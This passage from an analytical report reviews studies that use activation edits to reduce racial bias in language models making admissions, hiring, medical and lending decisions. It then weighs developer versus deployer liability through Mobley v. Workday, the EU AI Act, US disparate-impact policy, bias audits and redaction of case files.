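The first vector's position along *u* is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5, and the second's is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Subtracting 5*u* from the first and 10*u* from the second gives (4, −3) in both cases, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two applications.

Averaging moves both vectors to the midpoint *m* between the groups, which is 7.5 here:

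$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Both vectors become (8.5, 3). Averaging is usually the gentler edit. If the model has only ever produced positions between 5 and 10, averaging keeps the position within that range, while projection sets it to zero, a value the model has never produced.

Either edit can remove information about more than race. If a better grade average moves the vector by (1, 0), part of that movement lies along *u*. Both edits delete that part and leave (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so the model loses a fifth of the signal about grades.

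### The admissions and hiring tests

A model might need several directions to represent race, which together form a race subspace. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a race subspace in two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They gave the models invented applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. The university applications listed a grade average, campus clubs and recommendation letters, and the job applications listed experience, a degree and referrals. The applicant's name signalled race, using 100 names each for Asian, Black, Latino and white applicants. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to each application.

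The prompt gave each university's acceptance rate as 1%, but Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names.

To measure bias, the researchers gave each profile a name from each of the four groups and compared the decisions:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions on profile *i*, with "Yes" counted as 1 and "No" as 0. It is 0 if all four agree, 0.43 if one differs from the rest, and 0.5 if they split evenly. Gemma's admissions score of 13.54 therefore means the decision changed with the name on 27% to 31% of profiles.

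Asking the models to be fair did not work. When the researchers added an instruction not to discriminate by race, gender or religion, Gemma's admissions score rose to 19.60 and its acceptance rate fell by 25 percentage points. Adding that discrimination was "illegal and unethical" raised the score to 23.07. In hiring, the same two instructions raised the score from 8.55 to over 20. Some other instructions reduced Gemma's score to zero, but only because it rejected everyone. Llama, by contrast, usually accepted almost everyone. A low BiasScore is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the acceptance rate stays reasonable.

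### Finding and averaging the race subspace

To find the subspace, Nguyen and Tan swapped parts of the residual stream between applications. Suppose Gemma would admit Scott but reject an applicant named Deandre with the same record. The researchers run the model on Scott's application and replace part of its vector with the corresponding part from a different application, submitted under the name Deandre. If they have replaced the race information and nothing else, Gemma should now reject Scott. They call this swap an interchange intervention:

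$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

*H(t)* is the vector for Scott's application and *H(s)* is the one for Deandre's. $P_R$ keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the candidate subspace *R*, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. Training adjusts *R* so that the swaps produce the expected decision as often as possible.

In Gemma, swaps at the last token of the prompt gave the expected decision up to 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring, compared with about half by chance. They also worked better than swapping the whole vector, so the subspace isolated something useful. But the expected decision is the one the model gives when the name changes, so the subspace could include anything a name signals, such as gender or class. It is also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

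The researchers then edited the subspace at the layer where swaps had worked best. The table shows the effect on Gemma.

| Task and edit | BiasScore | Asian (% accepted) | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
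| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Hiring, projection | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaging reduced the score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Projection did better in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Projecting out 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant in both tasks.

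### Moving the subspace to new settings

Nguyen and Tan next applied the subspace from the admissions task at layer 11 in three new settings: the hiring task, admissions profiles presented as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, and prompts that stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name. The table shows each BiasScore, followed by the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

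| New setting | No edit | Race averaging | Random projection | Averaging the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

The edit reduced bias by 63% when transferred to the hiring task, but projecting out random dimensions reduced it by 46%, so most of the improvement might be unrelated to race. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 400 profiles. If the test was that size, the difference between the remaining bias scores, 2.67 and 3.95, amounts to about a dozen profiles.

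With the bulleted list, averaging made the model useless by cutting its acceptance rates from 37–44% to 1–5%. Besides changing the layout, the bulleted prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, and told Gemma to "consider carefully" instead of to "be very selective". The test can't show which change broke the edit, but it shows that a fix can fail when someone revises the prompt for the same task.

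Stating applicants' race in the prompt reversed the original bias. Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white-associated names in the first admissions test, but only 19% of applicants described as white. Averaging the race subspace reduced this bias considerably, but averaging the entire vector reduced it almost as much, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the race subspace.

Transfer in the opposite direction gave different results. A subspace from the bulleted prompts cut bias in the sentence version by 41% and barely changed the acceptance rate. A subspace from the hiring task cut admissions bias by 30%. Nguyen and Tan could not explain why transfer between the two prompt formats worked in only one direction.

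The edits worked less well on Llama. In admissions, averaging reduced its score from 14.20 to 9.58, but the group with the highest acceptance rate changed from Asian to white applicants. In hiring, averaging raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84. When the researchers applied the admissions subspace to hiring, Llama hired everyone.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reported much better transfer with larger models. They gave models real résumés with the names and pronouns changed, and asked whether to interview the candidates for IT jobs. In simple prompts, instructions against bias kept the racial gap in interview rates below about 2 percentage points in four open models: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, and Mistral Small 24B.

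Adding realistic details brought the bias back despite the instructions. When the prompt included Meta's name, job locations and description of its culture, Mistral's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

To look for race and gender directions, the researchers used a separate set of short decision scenarios written by a language model. At each layer, they computed the average activation for each group and took the difference. They rescaled this difference so that the numbers that naturally vary most would not dominate, then set every token's position along the resulting direction to the midpoint between the groups. This is the averaging edit from the example above, with one direction for race and one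 for gender at each layer.

The edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The researchers also tested it with a different cue, replacing the names with an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap too. The researchers had found the direction using only names, so the models probably represent both cues partly in the same way.

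After the edits, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models, but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. The researchers had switched to midpoints because projecting the directions out severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit also changed overall interview rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma-3's rise. If two equally sized groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to match the higher one adds 6 points to the average. Closing an equally large gender gap the same way would bring the total to 12 points, less than the 13.5-point rise.

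### Why the results might differ

The size of the edit is one likely reason. Nguyen and Tan replaced nearly a quarter of the dimensions in Gemma's vector, whereas Karvonen and Marks changed two directions per layer. A 500-dimensional subspace could easily contain information about an applicant's record, particularly in a new layout. Giving every applicant the average value would then push the model towards the same decision for all of them. This fits the bulleted test, where Gemma went from rejecting most applicants to rejecting nearly all of them. It also fits Llama, which went from hiring about 70% of applicants to hiring them all.

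The training prompts also differed. Nguyen and Tan trained each subspace on a single template, so it could depend on that template's wording. Karvonen and Marks drew their scenarios from a set of 116 templates covering several kinds of decision. Averaging over varied prompts should cancel out much of the effect of any one prompt's peculiarities. However, the set included hiring decisions, so their result is better evidence of transfer between prompts and cues than between tasks.

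The two studies also edited in different places. Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer, so attention heads in later layers could still copy the racial signal from the applicant's name again. Karvonen and Marks prevented this by editing every token at every layer.

Model size may matter as well, since models with 12 to 27 billion parameters might represent race more consistently than models with 2 or 3 billion. The models in the two studies also started with biases in opposite directions, which suggests that they handled race differently. The direction of the bias shouldn't affect the averaging, because moving both groups to the midpoint closes a gap whichever group it favours. Gemma 2B's preference for white-associated names is unusual for its generation, since none of the models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues audited significantly favoured white applicants.

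Finally, the two measures of bias can disagree. If a model accepts only the Black applicant on one profile and only the white applicant on the next, the interview rates are equal, so the gap that Karvonen and Marks measured is zero. The BiasScore is high, however, because the name changed both decisions. Karvonen and Marks's edit could therefore have closed the average gap while some individual decisions still depended on the name. They also compared the edited models with unedited ones but not with models edited along a random direction, a control that proved important in the smaller study.

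### Other tasks, including reoffending

None of these researchers tested a direction edit on a language model doing legal work. The closest experiment is by Anderson and colleagues, who used a transformer that reads tables of data instead of text. It predicted urinary tract infections in young children and reoffending among defendants in the Broward County COMPAS records. They derived race vectors from each dataset and added them to the model's activations on both datasets.

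Bias, measured as the average change in predicted probability when a person's race changed, fell in seven of eight tests. A vector from the infection data reduced bias on the reoffending data by 8.9 percentage points, although accuracy also fell by 4.3 points. But one vector from the reoffending data reduced bias on infections by 12.5 points while increasing it by 16.5 points on reoffending, the task it came from.

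It is premature to take the transfer as evidence, as Anderson and colleagues do, that the model may share a representation of race across tasks. Unlike projection or averaging, adding the same vector to two others leaves the difference between them unchanged. Adding (2, 2) to both vectors in the earlier example gives (9, 3) and (12, 7), which still differ by (3, 4). If the researchers added the same vector to both versions of each record, the predictions could move closer only because later layers became less sensitive to the difference. Many large disturbances might have that effect, so the experiment needs a random vector of the same length as a control.

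Gains on stereotype tests can also shrink on new data. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned vectors on the BBQ questions. The vectors improved results on BBQ by 12.8% on average, but by 8.3% on the CLEAR-Bias benchmark and only 1% on StereoSet.

A model can have a race direction even when its decisions show no bias. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3% of applications with white-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. But inside the model, the difference between the groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the middle layers, the model denied almost all of the 32 white applicants they tested, whom it had previously approved.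 Vectors from pairs of same-race names had much less effect.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. Their experiment shows that the model's decision can respond to the direction, but a multiplier of 40 is far outside ordinary use. Adding the difference once would make an average white application look like an average Black one, and Gemma approved applications from both groups at the same rate. The largest changes in Gemma came from pushing white applicants towards the Black average, while in Qwen2.5-14B they came from editing the applications of Black applicants.

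### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder, which learns thousands of features from a model's activations. Each feature has its own direction, and turning a feature up or down is called feature steering. Because the autoencoder separates features automatically, researchers hoped they could remove an unwanted concept without disturbing much else.

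Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate changes left the model's general knowledge mostly intact, while larger ones damaged it. But a feature's effects were hard to predict from the text that activated it. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Two features related to neutrality and considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. In a limited comparison on political questions, changing the prompt was about as precise as steering.

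Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for race features in two Gemma 2 models using hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black responded to "African American", but in the smaller model it also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

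Turning this feature up increased how often the models predicted that a patient would become belligerent, by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would not have known why the prediction changed.

Switching the feature off helped with a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a particular condition and counted how often the patient was Black.

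| Condition | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The benefit mostly disappeared in more realistic tasks, in which the models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether to give pain medication. Switching off seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one had no effect on the racial difference in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It significantly reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test.

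Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, the model's representation of race is more spread out and mixed with medical concepts. The type of output may also matter. In the invented cases, the model has to write the patient's race, so switching off a feature that promotes those words directly changes the result. In a risk assessment, race affects a yes-or-no answer through the model's associations with race, which other features can also carry.

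Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders on the mortgage model and found no features that clearly represented race, even though adding the race direction changed the model's decisions. Race may be spread over many features, or their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. The method has since improved, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that feature steering can perform almost as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights. But it also calls this steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

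### When a model represents race too little

All of these edits assume that a model will be fairer if race has less influence inside it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where the opposite seems true. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a statement, such as one relating "black" to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would reject the statements and would pair "black" with the negative word in about half of the implicit prompts.

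Alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, it increased the share of pairings that linked "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time.

Sun, Mao and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racism had no effect. To check, they used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for these words into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour, and measured how the probability of each answer changed:

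$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the activations pointed more towards colour than race. On the implicit prompts, the aligned model scored 0.188 and the base model −0.022. With names, which made the racial cue clear, they scored −0.345 and −0.038, so the aligned model represented race more strongly than the base model. Alignment seems to have weakened the model's representation of race only where the words were ambiguous.

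That distinction helps explain why race can matter more after alignment in other settings. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) estimates that the effect of a candidate being Black on hiring choices was about four times as large in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

The researchers then made the 8B model more aware of race. They inserted its activations for the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts. This reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2% and worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.4%. It also reduced bias on the explicit prompts and on BBQ. But fine-tuning all the layers raised the share of responses without a clear answer from 0.7% to 16.8%. Fine-tuning only the early layers kept this share to 3.7%.

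Some pairings in this test may not show racial bias. A model might link "black" to "revolver" because many revolvers are that colour. Sun, Mao and colleagues count the pairing as biased because a reader could reasonably take it as racial, whatever the model represents internally.

The results are consistent with the success of the hiring edit. A name on a résumé can signal race clearly enough to affect a decision, and removing that signal can make the decision fairer. In the word-pairing test, the model's training against racism could help only once the model had detected race. An edit that erased race everywhere could therefore make hiring decisions fairer while worsening bias in the word-pairing test.

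## What can the developer fix, and what falls to the deployer?

A developer can reduce bias that appears across many tasks, or in a common task such as hiring. A deployer can test the model on its own prompts and files, which the developer rarely sees. Ma and colleagues argue that because racial bias depends on context, the law should hold deployers responsible for it. Their experiment partly supports this argument, but most steps in the argument have problems.

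### The case for deployer liability

The argument has four steps:

1. A model represents racial bias partly in ways that are specific to each kind of task, so no single edit removes it everywhere.
2. A developer can't anticipate every use of its model, and measuring the bias in a particular use may require private information that the developer doesn't have.
3. A deployer knows the task and controls how the model performs it.
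4. The law should therefore place liability on the deployer.

Ma and colleagues say only that deployer liability "may be a necessary component" of a wider approach, and they make an exception for developers who can obtain data from the deployer's use. Stanford Law School's announcement makes the stronger claim that holding deployers accountable would be more effective, although Nyarko says in it that developers should answer for some of the harm.

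The first step depends on the cross-context result, which may be weaker because that test pruned fewer neurons. The step also covers only pruning, and developers have other methods. The hiring audits suggest that developers can change how a model treats names, although newer models still penalise dialect. If a developer found a fix that worked across tasks and racial cues, there would be much less reason to single out deployers, but nobody has demonstrated one.

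Developers could test for some of the task-specific bias that the second step assumes they don't know about. The purchase experiment used no private data, only invented requests and a list of 64 names. A developer could run the same experiment for hiring, lending or charging memos, since people are known to use models for these. The second step is more convincing for unusual tasks and for bias that depends on details in a deployer's own files.

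A deployer may know the task and still be unable to fix the model. If the model is closed, the deployer sends it requests over the internet and never receives the weights, so only the developer can prune neurons, the kind of edit that Ma and colleagues tested. If the model is open, like Llama, the deployer can prune them too. A small deployer may also have nobody who knows how to run an audit.

Even if the first three steps were sound, they wouldn't show that only one company should be liable. Suppose a model rates speakers of African American English as less hireable in every setting, and an employer's long prompt adds a separate gap between names. The developer is better placed to fix the first problem and the employer the second, so the law could hold each responsible for its own part.

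### *Mobley v. Workday*

A third company often operates between the developer of a general model and the organisation that makes the decision. Workday sells recruiting software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He sued Workday in 2023, and the company responded that it was a software vendor, not an employer.

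In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The court reasoned that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries it out.

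The court also described a case that shows a problem with holding only deployers liable. A vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it don't. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor couldn't be held liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

In this ruling, the court decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible enough to proceed, so Ma and colleagues overstate it when they cite it as agreement that screening companies should be liable. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that the judge has rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, which leaves the claim of disparate impact.

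The case has moved on several times since:

- In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. More than 15,000 have joined.
- In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
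- In June 2026 the court allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. It held that Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct and not on whether its customers are liable, according to the same lawyers' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.
- In July 2026 the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.
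- In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants, including on race. Workday opposed this in November and asked the court to break up the age group. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The May 2026 ruling partly supports Ma and colleagues. Workday has no legal right to demand its customers' applicant data, and the developer of a general model usually has even less access to that data. But the ruling also shows why a deployer may not know about a bias. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged. A vendor that follows this advice has a reason not to share the results with customers, because sharing them can end the privilege.

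Workday's defence also relies on context. The company says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that a court could therefore judge its role only job by job. That argument is stronger if bias varies greatly with context, and applicants might then have to sue one employer at a time. Few could, because applicants usually can't tell which features an employer had switched on.

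None of these rulings decides whether a company that supplies only a general model could also be liable. Such a company would be harder to classify as an employer's agent, because employers don't usually delegate rejecting applicants to it.

### The EU AI Act

Ma and colleagues also cite the European Union's AI Act, which they say places extra duties on deployers in high-risk uses. The Act supports their argument less than this suggests, because it places the heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must, among other things, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and assigning competent people to oversee it.

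A company's role can change under Article 25. If it adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. An employer that builds a résumé screener on a general model would take on a provider's heavier duties, while one that buys a finished screener would not. The Act puts most of the burden on the company that adapts the model to the task. Ma and colleagues would call many of these companies deployers, so the disagreement is partly about terms.

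Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't require any of them to remove racial bias from every possible use.

The high-risk duties haven't started yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That could help with audits, because a company can't compare real outcomes by race without data on race, which EU law protects as sensitive.

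### Disparate impact in the United States since 2025

The US government has largely reversed its position on the legal theory behind *Mobley*. In 2024, the EEOC filed a brief arguing that an AI vendor could be directly liable for discrimination caused by its product (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the EEOC's guidelines on constitutional grounds.

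Title VII still allows private claims, and in March 2026 the *Mobley* court again let disparate-impact claims proceed, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). But with less federal enforcement, applicants have to do more of the work of proving a disparity, using data that employers and vendors hold.

A deployer that unknowingly uses a biased model probably lacks the intent needed for a disparate treatment claim. If courts also adopted the government's narrower view of disparate impact, Ma and colleagues' proposal to make deployers responsible might achieve little under federal law.

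Connecticut and New York City have laws that place responsibility on the employer, as Ma and colleagues recommend. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Neither law applies to a prosecutor who uses a model to draft a charging memo.

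### Audits on the deployer's own prompts

Stanford Law School's announcement suggests that regulators could require deployers to audit their models rigorously. The best evidence for such audits comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found a small racial gap with simple prompts and a larger one when the prompts included realistic details about the employer. A developer that tested only simple prompts would have missed most of the larger gap, while an employer that tested its own prompt could have found it.

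Such an audit needs far fewer cases than a comparison of real applicants. Take the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. The approximate number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is

$$n_{\text{real}} = 7.84 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{pairs}} = 7.84 \times \frac{q}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap, *p* is the share of applicants who pass, and *q* is the share of pairs in which changing the name changes the decision. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which uses the same significance and power levels as the charging experiment. If half of applicants pass, an employer would need about 8,700 real applicants in each group. With *q* at 5.8%, as in GPT-3.5, it would need about 1,000 independent pairs of applications that differ only in the name. A small firm could generate those in an afternoon, but it would need suitable names and realistic résumés.

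An audit like this can't detect the disparate impact of a rule that the model applies equally to everyone, such as a preference for certain postcodes. It can also give the wrong answer if it uses only one racial cue, as Tonneau and colleagues showed. The deployer has to repeat the audit whenever the developer updates the model or somebody rewrites the prompt, because the earlier result may no longer be valid.

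A deployer who finds a gap but doesn't have the model's weights can try to close it by adding a number to the prompt to anchor the answer, but only if a relevant number exists. The deployer can also tell the model not to discriminate, but similar instructions made Gemma's bias worse in the admissions test. Sometimes the only reliable remedy is to choose another model or stop using a model for that task.

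### Removing racial cues before the model reads a file

A model can't respond to a racial cue it never sees. Section 741 of California's Penal Code applies this idea to human prosecutors. In many cases, they must first evaluate a report with direct and indirect information about race redacted. They then review the full file and must document certain changes of decision, such as charging a case they had rejected in the first review.

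Pulvino and colleagues note that redaction algorithms were one of the motivations for this law. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2021) built one, described in *Blind Justice*, that masked race-related information in police narratives. A large American district attorney's office used it to review incoming cases. The redaction made a suspect's race hard for a human reader to guess while keeping the other details of the case.

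Charging rates barely changed. The researchers had expected this because they had found little evidence that the office treated suspects differently by race beforehand. The study shows that redaction is practical, but it can't show how much redaction would reduce bias in a more biased office or model.

A deployer could run the same kind of program on a file before giving it to a language model. The model might still pick up clues to race that people miss, so the test with human readers doesn't guarantee that redaction would work. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Removing his name would leave that clue, and removing the college would also remove part of his education. Karvonen and Marks found that models responded to such colleges. Dialect in quotations is even harder to redact, because rewriting a suspect's statement could change the evidence.

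Redaction also doesn't address unequal policing or a model's lean towards prosecution, and it may remove information prosecutors could use to correct a disparity. Pulvino and colleagues cite research suggesting that some state prosecutors offset racial disparities when they know the cases reaching them reflect earlier bias. A prosecutor who can't see race can't do this for an individual suspect, although the office could still compare outcomes across all its cases.

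The two-stage process leaves another gap. Running the model only on the redacted report largely protects its first recommendation from racial cues, but the cues return if somebody runs it again on the full file.

### Human review

A lawyer who reads a draft carefully can catch a missing fact or an unlawful search, but racial bias is much harder to catch because the lawyer sees only one version of the case. A memo recommending charges against a Black suspect may look reasonable unless the reviewer can compare it with the memo the model would have written about a white suspect in the same case. Reviewers can find this bias only by looking at many cases together or running an audit.

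People also tend to accept automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. Pulvino and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which pilots accepted such suggestions even when contradictory information was available.

Prosecutors may have little time to resist this tendency. Incoming criminal cases have risen by about 5% a year since their sharp drop in 2020, while staff in prosecutors' offices grew by only 5.1% in total from 2005 to 2020.

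The drafts can make checking harder. When GPT-3.5 noted a legal problem in its memo, it still recommended prosecution 36% of the time. In one report, the police had stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found crack cocaine. The model cited the seriousness of the offence but didn't flag the search as probably unlawful. A prosecutor who read only the memo could easily miss the problem. A prosecutor who read the police report and decided whether to charge before opening the draft would be more likely to notice it, but would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.
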